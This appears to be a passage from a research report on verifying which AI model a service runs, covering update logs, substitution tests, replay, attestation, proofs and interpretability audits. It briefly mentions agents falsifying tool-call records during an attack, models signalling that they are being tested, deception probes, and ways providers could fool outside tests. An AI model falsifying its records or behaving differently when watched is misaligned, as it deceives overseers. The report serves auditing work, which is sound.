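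European law already attaches a duty to such changes. The investigation announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) covers whether X had to send the Commission a risk assessment before deploying Grok's functions. The duty depends on how much a new function affects the platform's risks, so it can apply even if the weights stay the same. But the company first has to decide which systems its reports cover. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that Grok comes in three variants and that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed it. The investigation was still undecided in early December 2026.

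### Recording descent

Dated snapshots are the simplest version record. A name such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 works like a tag in Git. It refers to the same model as long as the provider keeps its promise not to reassign the name, and customers cannot check whether it has.

A developer can offer stronger evidence by signing the weights. It computes a hash of the weight files and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those files. This helps people who download a model detect whether their copy was altered in transit. Customers of a hosted model never receive the files, so they have nothing to check against the signature. A signature records descent only if the signed statement includes the parent model's hash and the step that produced the new model from it.

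*AuditableLLM* (2025) describes a log that records every such step. It keeps a base model fixed and trains a small set of additional weights, usually less than 1 per cent of the total. After update t, the software subtracts the old values of these weights from the new ones to get the difference Δ_t. It then computes

h_t = H(h_(t-1) || H(m_t || H(Δ_t) || time_t))

Here m_t describes the update, including its type and reason, and h_(t-1) is the value from the previous update. The entry can also include a hash of the training data and the signature of the customer who asked for the change. This matters when a person who asked the company to remove their data from a model later doubts that it did.

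The researchers tested the log on 1,000 simulated updates. They ran 20 trials each of deleting, reordering and corrupting records, and the checking program found the first bad record every time, in less than 0.04 seconds. Logging added 3.4 milliseconds to each training step, slowing it by 5.7 per cent. But the prototype stores the log with the provider, so someone outside still has to hold an earlier value of h_t.

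The verification that *AuditableLLM* offers without access to the model's internals checks only that the records are consistent with one another. To confirm that the records match the model, an auditor must recompute Δ_t and its hash, which requires the weights from before and after the update. The design also assumes that the provider trains the model as described and might alter the log only afterwards. The paper explicitly excludes the case of a provider that trains the model in private and then writes a false history ending in the right weights.

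### Authorised changes and their effects

If the provider is honest and an outside party holds a value of h_t, an update log can prove which changes the provider recorded, in what order and for what stated reason. If the log is linked to signed approvals, it can also show who permitted each change. Weights that the log does not account for are good evidence of an unauthorised or unrecorded change. A log of weight updates would not reveal a new system prompt or picture-editing feature, so the operator has to record those changes as well.

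Knowing that a change was authorised is weak evidence about its effects. The GPT-4o update went through OpenAI's normal process, and the company knew exactly which version it had released, since it was able to roll it back. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to go ahead. It later judged that several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably caused the sycophancy together, although each had looked beneficial alone. A perfect log would have listed all of these changes as approved.

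*AuditableLLM* therefore checks behaviour separately. In its full procedure, an auditor verifies the chain, tests the updated model and then issues a certificate containing the current value of h_t. This is much more useful than a certificate with only a product name, because someone who reads it in December can look up h_t in the log and count the updates since March. They would still need outside tests, or attestation by the hardware, to know that the company's servers are running the last model in that log.

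## Checking which model produced an output

A version record shows which configuration an operator says it deployed. To find out whether that configuration produced a particular answer, a checker has to test the service from outside, recompute the answer, or obtain a signed report or a mathematical proof about the computation. These methods differ in what they require of the operator and in whom the checker has to trust.

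| Method | What the checker needs | What the checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | Ordinary access to the service, and a genuine copy of the model for comparison | That the copy is genuine and the operator does not recognise the test questions |
| Replay | The weights, the full input, and a record of settings, software and hardware | That the record covers everything the operator ran |
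| Hardware attestation | A signed report from the operator's processors | The chip makers, and the software that the report identifies |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A proof computed by the operator, and a published commitment to the weights | The cryptography, and that the commitment belongs to the right model |

Operators have a financial reason to secretly substitute a smaller or more heavily compressed model, because it costs less to run and the customer sees only text. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an earlier test of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. The answers from 11 of them did not match the output of Meta's published weights.

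### Comparing answers from outside

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their most common answers differ. When Bruckner asked several models thirty times each for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, and GPT-4o mainly answered 42, 37 or 57. An auditor can therefore collect many short answers from a service and compare their distribution with that of the genuine model.

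Bruckner did this for 165 models, asking ten such questions in four languages, and paid $34.44 for about 326,000 answers. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for two identical distributions and 1 for two with no answer in common. The divergence was typically 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.46 between the answers of different models. The auditor accepts a claimed identity if the divergence is below a threshold. With the threshold set so that false acceptances and false rejections were equally common, the rate of each was 7.3 per cent. With only eight of the forty question-language combinations, or about 120 one-word answers, it was 10.6 per cent.

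Those error rates come from comparing a deployment with itself. When two providers served the same model, the median distance rose to 0.23, and ten of 34 such pairs exceeded the 5th percentile of distances between different models. Bruckner describes these ten as further apart than two distinct models typically are, but exceeding that threshold means only that they are further apart than the most similar 5 per cent of pairs of different models. Compressed or updated weights could explain such distances without any fraud.

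Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asks for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell" and calculates which of 94 known models most probably gave them. For each candidate model, the program adds up this score over all the answers:

log[(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)]

Here n is the number of times the candidate gave that answer when Parikh sampled it, N is the number of samples for that question, and V is the number of distinct answers from all the models, plus one. The 0.1 prevents a single unfamiliar answer from ruling a model out. Suppose N is 8, V is 20, and the service answers "petrichor". The fraction is 0.51 for a model that gave this answer five times and 0.01 for a model that never gave it, so one word favours the first model by about fifty to one. With forty answers, the method identified the right model 92.5 per cent of the time, against 1.1 per cent by chance.

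In October 2026, Parikh applied the method to 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers. Each endpoint is one provider's offer of one model. Ninety-two matched the advertised model. The clearest exception was advertised as Llama 4 Maverick but answered like Google's Gemma 4. Its billing also matched Gemma 4. Different models split text into tokens differently, and for three test messages the endpoint charged for 20, 43 and 24 input tokens, which are exactly Gemma 4's counts. Maverick's are 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release and did not address the token counts. Within a week the endpoint had disappeared from OpenRouter. Of the other three exceptions, one looks like the advertised model with its reasoning turned off, and two remain unexplained.

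A provider that substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this case. The auditor runs the claimed model over each response and adds up how improbable its tokens were, which gives the response's surprise. The score is

z = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Honest providers also affect these scores by choosing their own temperature (the setting for how varied the answers are), adding default system prompts or penalising repetition. These choices shift the whole batch of responses, while a substitute model adds individual odd ones. The auditor therefore picks the temperature that best centres the scores on zero and counts the responses that still score above 3. The auditor raises an alarm only if this count exceeds what the genuine model produces under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

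With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, the test raised false alarms at most 6.9 per cent of the time on each of 26 honest endpoints. Mei and colleagues then simulated a provider that swaps 10 per cent of its responses. In 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request type, the test caught the swapping at least 69 per cent of the time. It nearly always failed in one combination, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model on the developer's own platform and the requests resembled those of ordinary users. There it caught the swapping at most 7 per cent of the time, even with a quarter of the responses swapped. An auditor who suspects a developer of moving customers between neighbouring versions would face much the same problem. The test also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt in 79 to 99 per cent of audits, so an auditor cannot tell from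 an alarm whether the model has changed or something around it, such as the system prompt.

Substitution seems to be far more common among unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to closed models such as GPT-5, including in countries where the developer does not offer it. They found 17 of these services used across 187 research papers. They tested eight models on each of three services, using a classifier that recognises models from their answers to a prepared set of questions. On 11 of the 24 endpoints, the classifier picked a different model from the one advertised. On two services, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

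On endpoints the researchers had set up themselves, the classifier wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest cases and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. At that false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one mismatch, so most of the 11 mismatches probably reflect a real difference. Not all of them suggest cost-cutting, because in two cases the classifier identified a larger model than the one advertised (GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini). A match is also not very reassuring. The classifier recognised Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three services, but the model's accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37 per cent there and 84 per cent on Google's own API, and the researchers could not establish why.

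### When the provider knows the questions

A provider that recognises the test questions can send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. It could also hide an answer key in the system prompt or fine-tune the cheaper model to imitate the genuine model's answers. Parikh lists all three methods but did not test any of them.

Rewording the questions seems less likely to prevent this than Bruckner expects. Bruckner argues that there are endless ways to ask for a random colour, and that a provider that matched the genuine model on all of them would more or less have to run it, but leaves the test of reworded questions to later work. Whatever the wording, requests for a one-word answer are easy to spot and cost almost nothing to serve, so a provider could send all of them to the genuine model. Mei and colleagues' prompts come from real conversations, programming and mathematics,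 and would be harder for a provider to single out.

Ristea and Mavroudis suggest splitting the questions into a public set, which lets anyone repeat a check, and a secret set that changes over time. If a service's answers stay the same on the public questions but shift on the secret ones, the provider has probably adapted to the published test. The auditor would also have to vary accounts, locations and usage patterns so that the requests look like ordinary traffic.

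An outside test also needs a genuine reference to compare with. For an open model, the auditor can run the published weights. For a closed model, the usual reference is the developer's own service, which doesn't help if the developer is under suspicion. An auditor with access before release could collect answers then and compare them with the public service's answers later. That would probably reveal a switch to a very different model, but the *API-TAIL* results suggest it could miss a switch to a neighbouring version.

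### Why the same input can give different numbers

An auditor who has the weights can check an individual answer more directly by running the recorded input through the recorded configuration and comparing the results. The results often differ even when nobody has changed anything. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model given the same prompt 1,000 times, with the random choice of tokens switched off, produced 80 different answers.

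These differences come from rounding. A computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. It adds 0.4 to 100, rounds 100.4 to 100, adds another 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

The graphics processors (GPUs) that run most large models split each long sum into parts and work on them in parallel. How they split it depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests in the batch. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference in the last digit of a sum can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

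### Measuring the difference

Karvonen and colleagues accept that small differences will occur and measure how large they are. Many systems pick a token by adding random noise to each candidate's score and taking the highest total:

z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

Here ℓ_i is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature and g_i is the noise. The noise comes from a seed, a starting number that determines the whole random sequence, so a verifier who knows the seed can regenerate it. The verifier runs the provider's finished text through a trusted copy of the model and calculates, at each position,

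δ = z(verifier's choice) − z(provider's token)

If the verifier and the provider would have picked the same token, δ is zero. It is slightly above zero if rounding changed the choice between two nearly tied tokens, and large if the provider's token should have been very unlikely. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs. This method distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A subtler change, compressing the intermediate values that the software stores between tokens, took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

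In a variant of the method, the provider also sends a compressed fingerprint of the activations, so two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights. But a provider could write any text, run it through the right model and send the genuine fingerprints. The fingerprints would show that the model had processed the text, but not that the model had generated it.

DiFR still requires someone to decide which differences count as harmless. For the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, a widely used software library produced deviations about as large as those from deliberate compression, and the researchers left that library out of their main set of honest runs. When they pooled honest runs from different types of GPU, the standard score could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 for that model.

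The verifier also needs the weights, and normally the random seeds. A customer of an open model can do without the seeds by requesting answers at temperature zero, which removes the sampling noise. But a dishonest provider could then serve the proper model only at temperature zero.

### What to record for an exact replay

Any tolerance leaves room for a determined cheat, who could hide messages in the choice between nearly equal tokens or run unreported work on the same chips. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that a verifier can often do without it. On unmodified software, repeated runs matched in every bit as long as certain conditions stayed the same. An operator who wants its outputs to be reproducible in this way has to record:

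- the type of hardware (different cards of the same type gave identical results)
- the exact weights, in the compressed format that it serves
- the parallel layout, meaning how it divides the model among several GPUs
- the software versions, including any custom code
- the batch size at each step of the computation

Only the batch size changes constantly, and recording it usually takes one whole number per step. The content of the other requests in the batch never affected the result. If a server mixes requests at different stages, the record must also include their stages and lengths. To reproduce the final text, the verifier also needs the complete input, the seed and the sampling settings, since the list covers only the model's own arithmetic.

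The verifier does not have to own the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of four types of NVIDIA GPU. In one test on part of a small model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. The operator can store just a hash of one set of activations from late in the computation, because that hash would almost certainly change if anything earlier had differed.

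Some operators use software whose results do not depend on the batch size, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek does for its V4 model. These operators can leave the batch size out of the record, but an auditor cannot tell from their outputs whether extra, unreported requests ran in the same batch.

### How many answers to check

Replaying everything would be expensive, so a verifier checks a random sample. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them, the probability of finding at least one false record is

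P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Each check has a probability of 1 − p of landing on a true record, so (1 − p)^k is the probability that all k of them do. With 0.1 per cent of the records false and 3,200 checked,

P = 1 − 0.999^3200 ≈ 1 − 0.04 = 0.96

The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so 3,200 checks give practically the same assurance for ten million records as for a billion. Cankaya estimates that this many replays of a large model would occupy about three server processors for a day, or at least thirty including the overhead of imitating a GPU.

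The rarer the cheating, the more records the verifier has to check. If 0.01 per cent of the records are false, the verifier has to check about 30,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If only one record in a million is false, a verifier who checks 3,200 has a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it. Sampling is therefore useful against systematic cheating, but in a dispute over one answer the verifier should replay that answer.

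The formula also assumes that the verifier draws each record independently, but Cankaya's 3,200 records come from 50 complete batches of 64 requests. This has little effect on P if the false records are scattered among the batches. If they instead fill whole batches, as they might when one server runs the wrong model, the verifier has in effect made only 50 draws, and P falls to about 0.05. Taking one request from each of 3,200 batches would restore the higher value of P.

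The operator also has to commit to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will choose, for example by publishing a Merkle root. The verifier cannot sample a computation that the operator never recorded.

### Where exact replay fails

Some kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU, let parallel units add their results to a shared total as each one finishes, so the order of addition depends on timing and changes from run to run. In Cankaya's tests, this happened only with certain kernels for weights stored as small whole numbers. It made the outputs of one model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, impossible to reproduce exactly. For another model, switching to a different kernel solved the problem, so operators can sometimes avoid it.

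On NVIDIA's Hopper chips, inputs shorter than about 250 tokens sometimes triggered proprietary kernels that Cankaya's program cannot imitate. These kernels are deterministic, so a verifier with the same hardware could still replay the run. All the experiments used NVIDIA chips. The program has not yet been extended to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, though repeated runs of several such models did match on real GPUs. Most leading models are of this type.

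Cankaya did not test training runs, where additions that depend on timing occur in more places. Some developers already prefer deterministic alternatives, but a verifier cannot assume that an old training run is reproducible.

Replay requires the weights, so customers of a closed model cannot do it themselves. An outside auditor could run the replay on the developer's premises and compare the hash of the weights there with the hash in the version record.

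### Attestation by the hardware

Hardware attestation can give outsiders evidence about a closed model without showing them its weights. The operator runs the software in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading or altering its contents. When the software starts, the hardware hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An outsider who verifies the signature and finds the expected hash has evidence that the machine started with the approved software, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains.

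The report also has to be recent and come from the right machine. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes the usual solution, in which the signed report includes a fresh random number from the outsider and the encryption key for their connection. This prevents the operator from reusing an old report or submitting one from another server.

GPUs also issue their own report. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), NVIDIA's report lets an outsider confirm that the chip is a genuine GPU of the stated generation in protected mode. The report does not identify the model, so the approved software has to check the hash of the weights as it loads them. In the arrangement Ristea and Mavroudis describe, the operator commits to the weights and serving configuration at the start, and the protected environment signs every answer with a key tied to the report. Any change to the configuration would produce a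 different report.

This protection used to have a reputation for being slow. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads with and without it on a server with eight GPUs. It reduced the rate at which the server produced answers by about 1 to 3 per cent with well-configured software, and by 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. Training slowed by 10 to 13 per cent. Nearly all of the slowdown came from communication with and between the chips. Asad and Grunseid both work for a confidential-computing company. They measured only speed, not whether the protection withstands an attack.

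The outsider still has to trust the chip makers and the design of their hardware. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* adds that attestation shows which code is running, but not that the code is harmless. The hash is useful only if it can be traced to source code that someone has audited and that others can rebuild identically. Otherwise the outsider learns only that the operator is still running the same unexamined program.

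Ristea and Mavroudis point out that attestation does not protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. A provider could also keep attested servers for its auditors and send ordinary customers to unattested ones, unless the customers' software requires a valid report for every connection.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the operator's hardware. The operator publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. For each answer, it computes a proof that the committed weights produced that answer from the given input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, and if the cryptography is sound, a false claim has almost no chance of passing. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a system that proves each layer of the model separately, so that many machines can share the work, and uses hashes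 to tie each layer's output to the next layer's input. The verifier also checks that the commitment belongs to the announced model.

The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a system from 2024, on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. Proving one run took 388 seconds, and checking the proof took 2.36 seconds. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proofs for three sizes of GPT-2, a much older model, took between 104 and 526 seconds on ordinary processors for just 16 tokens of text.

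Newer proof systems are faster. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a system for proofs about training, which includes proving one pass of a model over 512 tokens. This took 41 to 59 seconds for models with just over 1 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Karvonen and colleagues had repeated an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model of that size, one token at a time, would take 18 days. That now looks too pessimistic, because a single pass can cover a whole finished text. Still, two minutes per answer for a model much smaller than today's leading ones is practical for an occasional dispute but not for everyday traffic.

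*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also proposes a protocol that requires less computation. The operator puts all the intermediate values of a run into a Merkle tree, then reveals the values along one path through the network for the verifier to recompute. Building the tree took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12 milliseconds. The proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, and includes the weights on that path, so each proof reveals a little of the model. A single path covers only a small part of the computation, so an error elsewhere could go unnoticed.

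Like a hash, a proof covers only what goes into it, so its statement has to include the system prompt and output filters as well as the weights. Proof systems tend to need a specially rounded version of the model, such as the 12- and 16-bit versions in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, so the proof may be about a close copy of the model the operator normally serves.

### The right configuration and a bad answer

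If the bank replays BankGPT's mortgage recommendation and every bit matches, it knows that the recorded weights, prompt and settings produce this text from this input. It can rule out a substituted model or an edited answer, but it can't tell from the match whether the advice was good.

The check also doesn't verify the input. During the attack on Hugging Face, some agents falsified the records of their tool calls. A verifier who fed such a record back into the model would reproduce the agent's next step exactly without learning what the tool had done.

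The bank also wouldn't know why BankGPT recommended that mortgage. It could change the customer's income and run the model again. If the recommendation changed, the bank would know that the income mattered, but not how the model had used it. Replaying the original request regenerates every activation behind the answer, but these are millions of unlabelled numbers, and even a perfect match doesn't show what any of them represents.

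## What interpretability methods measure inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's activations represent and what the model does with them. Their findings can support three different claims about a property, such as the customer's age:

- *Readability*: someone who has the activations can tell whether the property is present.
- *Use*: the model's output depends on the property.
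- *Completeness*: the model contains nothing else that bears on the question.

Suppose researchers can tell from BankGPT's activations that a customer is over sixty. The model may have inferred this from the conversation without using it to recommend a mortgage. If the recommendation changes when researchers alter that part of the activations, BankGPT does use the customer's age. It might also use the customer's nationality, so a bank that wants to declare the assistant free of discrimination needs the completeness claim, that researchers have found everything that influences the recommendation, and this is by far the hardest claim to support.

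| Method | What researchers do | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Train a classifier on activations | Readability |
| Sparse autoencoder | Learn a long list of features and describe each activation as a mix of a few of them | Readability, including for properties nobody named in advance |
| Patching and steering | Change activations and watch the output | Use |
| Natural language autoencoder | Train one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild it from the description | Readability, plus guesses about use |

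### From a reading to an intention

People who hear of such findings usually want to know what the model is trying to do. Suppose someone accuses BankGPT of intending to sell customers the loans that earn the bank most. An argument from its activations would run like this:

1. A classifier can tell from BankGPT's activations whether it is about to recommend a high-margin loan.
2. The classifier responds to the margin, and not to something that merely accompanies it.
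3. BankGPT uses this information when it chooses a loan.
4. The information works as a goal, so it steers the choice towards high margins even when circumstances change.
5. Nothing else in the model counteracts this goal or explains the choice better.
6. Therefore, BankGPT intends to sell high-margin loans.

Premise 1 may hold only for the kinds of conversation the researchers tested. Premise 2 fails if high-margin loans also tend to run longer and the classifier has learned to detect long loans. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) raises the same doubt about evaluation awareness. Researchers at Anthropic found an internal signal that differs between tests and real use, and interpreted it as the model's belief that it is being tested. But a signal that responds to artificial wording or typical benchmark formatting would differ in the same way.

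Premise 3 requires an experiment that changes the activations, but such an experiment does not settle premise 4. In one of Anthropic's tests, researchers edited a description of the model's internal state from "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalized", fed the difference back into the model, and saw its answers change. Šekrst and Geld point out that the answers would have changed whether the state was a belief, a representation of the task's instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs. Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) object in *Reify This* that the whole enterprise treats abstractions and statistical artefacts as if they were concrete things.

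An auditor can partly answer this objection by defining "intends" in a way that tests can check. If the bank changes which loans have high margins and BankGPT's recommendations shift to those loans each time, then calling the state a "goal" helps predict what BankGPT will recommend, whatever the state really is. That would probably be enough for a regulator, but no such test can establish Premise 5, which is a completeness claim.

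### Probes and false alarms

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To build one for deception, they collect transcripts that people have labelled honest or deceptive, run them through the model and save the activations h at one layer (one of the successive stages of the computation). They then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that

p = σ(w·h + b)

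comes out near 1 for deceptive transcripts and near 0 for honest ones. Here w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model itself stays unchanged, and the calculation is so cheap that an operator could run it on all its traffic.

If the probe also works on transcripts it was not trained on, the readability claim is well supported. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) write in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the usual mistake is to treat the correlation as a cause. They recommend following any probe with an experiment that intervenes in the model.

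Probes have the same difficulty with rare misconduct as the AI auditors that read transcripts. Suppose a probe catches 90 per cent of deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones, and that 1 per cent of all transcripts are deceptive. Out of 10,000 transcripts, 100 are deceptive and the probe flags 90 of them. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 honest ones. The share of alarms that are right is

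90 / (90 + 99) ≈ 0.48

An auditor who accused the model of deception based on one alarm would therefore be wrong slightly more often than right. The absence of an alarm is more reliable in this example, since only 10 of the 9,811 transcripts without an alarm are deceptive. If only one transcript in a thousand were deceptive, about one alarm in twelve would be right.

Confirming each alarm with a second test that has the same error rates would raise the share of correct alarms from 48 to 99 per cent, provided the two tests' mistakes were unrelated. Two probes on the same activations would probably share many mistakes, so the second check should be of a different kind, such as a person reading the flagged transcripts. As with the sandbagging tests, error rates measured on deception that researchers requested may not hold for spontaneous deception.

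### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a list of features from the activations alone, so researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for, which they must do with a probe.

Researchers developed the method because neurons, the individual units inside a model that each output one number, had proved hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so their representations overlap.

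An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input by way of an internal code. In a common form of the sparse version, the code f and the reconstruction ĥ are

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises large codes, so most entries of f are zero for any given input. The code may have many times more entries than h, and each entry corresponds to a feature, a fixed direction in activation space.

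Nothing in this formula rewards features that people can understand. Šekrst and Geld explain that a person or another model names a feature afterwards, by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and writing down what they share. Researchers can test a name by using it to predict where the feature will be active on new text. A name can pass this test and then fail on different data if it describes only something correlated with the feature's real role.

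Sparse autoencoders provide poor evidence that something is absent from a model's internal state. Lan and colleagues warn of "absorption", in which a feature that seems to stand for a concept stays inactive on some inputs where the concept occurs. An auditor may therefore find the "deception" feature inactive even though the model is representing deception. The autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activations also loses information that the model needs. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the real activations at a single layer with the reconstruction usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Newer autoencoders may do better, but what they miss could still include what the auditor was looking for.

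### Patching and steering

Researchers test whether a model uses an internal feature by changing that feature and observing the effect. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature they had labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed it and put a feature for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap would very likely have failed if the "Texas" label had been wrong.

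The features in that experiment came from a second model that the researchers had trained to imitate Claude in a more readable form, so the explanation partly describes the imitation. Šekrst and Geld accept that the test is still somewhat independent, because Claude itself answered "Sacramento". They also note that each such analysis takes a lot of human work, while people use the model billions of times a day.

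Patching is a more systematic version. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, then copy the activation of a single component k from the first run into the second. The component's score is

Δ(k) = F(patched run) − F(second run)

where F measures the behaviour in question. Suppose the first prompt mentions Dallas and the second San Diego, and F is the model's score for "Austin" minus its score for "Sacramento". If F is −4 for the San Diego prompt and rises to 1 after patching, then Δ(k) is 5, which suggests that component k carries information about the state. By repeating this for many components, researchers assemble a circuit, the part of the model that they believe produces the behaviour.

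According to Lan and colleagues, a different second prompt may give different scores, and the ranking of components can flip if F uses probabilities instead of raw scores. The copied activation may also put the model in a state that no real input would produce. Researchers should also check that removing any component from the circuit makes it match the model less closely, since otherwise the circuit may include parts that do nothing. A component's low score is hard to interpret because another component may do the same job and take over when the first one changes.

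Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations instead of replacing them with activations from another run. It suits abstract properties such as gender, which a text can convey through many small cues.

### A bias audit by steering

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) developed an audit procedure based on steering. They tested small open models (7 or 8 billion weights) on simulated decisions about criminal convictions, credit, university admissions and medical diagnosis.

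The credit task required a direction that represents gender inside each model. The researchers ran sentences with masculine, feminine and neutral content through the model, recorded its activations, and measured how strongly it leaned towards "male" or "female" on each sentence. The steering vector v is a difference between weighted averages of these activations, with more weight given to sentences that produced a stronger lean.

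They then gave the model 1,000 loan applications with the applicant's gender marked "unknown" and changed the activations h to

h′ = (h − ρv̂) + λv

Here v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and ρ is how far h already lies along v̂, measured from the average for neutral sentences. Subtracting ρv̂ removes any information about gender the model had picked up from the application. The researchers varied λ from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2 and recorded the predicted probability of bad credit each time. The slope of a line fitted to these results is the model's sensitivity to gender. The model passes if the absolute value of the slope is below a limit the auditor regards as negligible.

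For comparison, Cyberey and colleagues ran black-box tests, which changed the prompt. The table gives the results in percentage points. A positive number means more predictions of bad credit for women, or more convictions for black defendants.

| Task and model | Explicit label in the prompt | Indirect cue in the prompt | Steering | Steering, vector from other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 | −4.82 |
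| Credit, Fin-Llama3-8B | 1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 | −2.15 |
| Conviction, Llama-3.1-8B | −14.44 | −1.41 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Conviction, Saul-7B | −14.70 | 2.91 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

The indirect cues were first names in the credit task and dialect in the conviction task, where the only evidence was a sentence spoken by the defendant. Llama-3.1-8B looked nearly neutral on credit with the explicit label, but steering showed that its predictions depended on gender. On admissions and diagnosis, most models showed differences of under one point and the two methods broadly agreed, so steering does not find bias in every task.

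Steering may create a dependence that real inputs would never trigger. The test with names provides some evidence against this, since Llama's gap grew to 4.26 points when the researchers used only the most strongly masculine and feminine names. But the gap fell to 1.26 when they included names that are at least 90 per cent male or female. The sizes of the slope and the black-box score are also not strictly comparable, because the slope describes a change of one unit in λ, while the score compares two groups of people.

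Steering along "gender" might also change the influence of other variables, such as how much an applicant's credit history affects the model's output. The researchers measured the influence of each of the other main variables before and after. On a scale from 0 to 1, steering changed these influences by at most 0.01, while adding names to the prompt changed them by up to 0.07, so steering isolated gender better.

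The conviction results are harder to interpret. All the models convicted more often when the researchers steered them towards the direction for black speakers. Yet explicitly stating that the defendant was black lowered the conviction rate, by more than 14 points in two of the models. Cyberey and colleagues see the disagreement between the two black-box tests as a sign that such tests are unreliable. I think both results may be correct, for different inputs. A model could convict black defendants less often when their race is stated but more often when other cues suggest it. To predict how defendants would fare, an auditor would need to know which kind of input the system receives in practice.

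The two steering vectors agreed on the direction of the bias in nearly every comparison, but for Saul-7B one gave a figure four times as large as the other's. An auditor could therefore report that the model depends on race, but not how much. The method also assumes that a single direction captures a concept, though the researchers acknowledge that some concepts need several, so a model that passes could still use gender in a way the vector misses.

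### Activations turned into text

The newest of these methods describes activations in ordinary English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to examine. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h where a word would normally go and describes it in a few short fragments. The other, the reconstructor, generates a reconstruction ĥ from that description alone. The researchers train both to make ĥ as close to h as possible. Anthropic says it uses reconstruction because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check directly whether a description is accurate.

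The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

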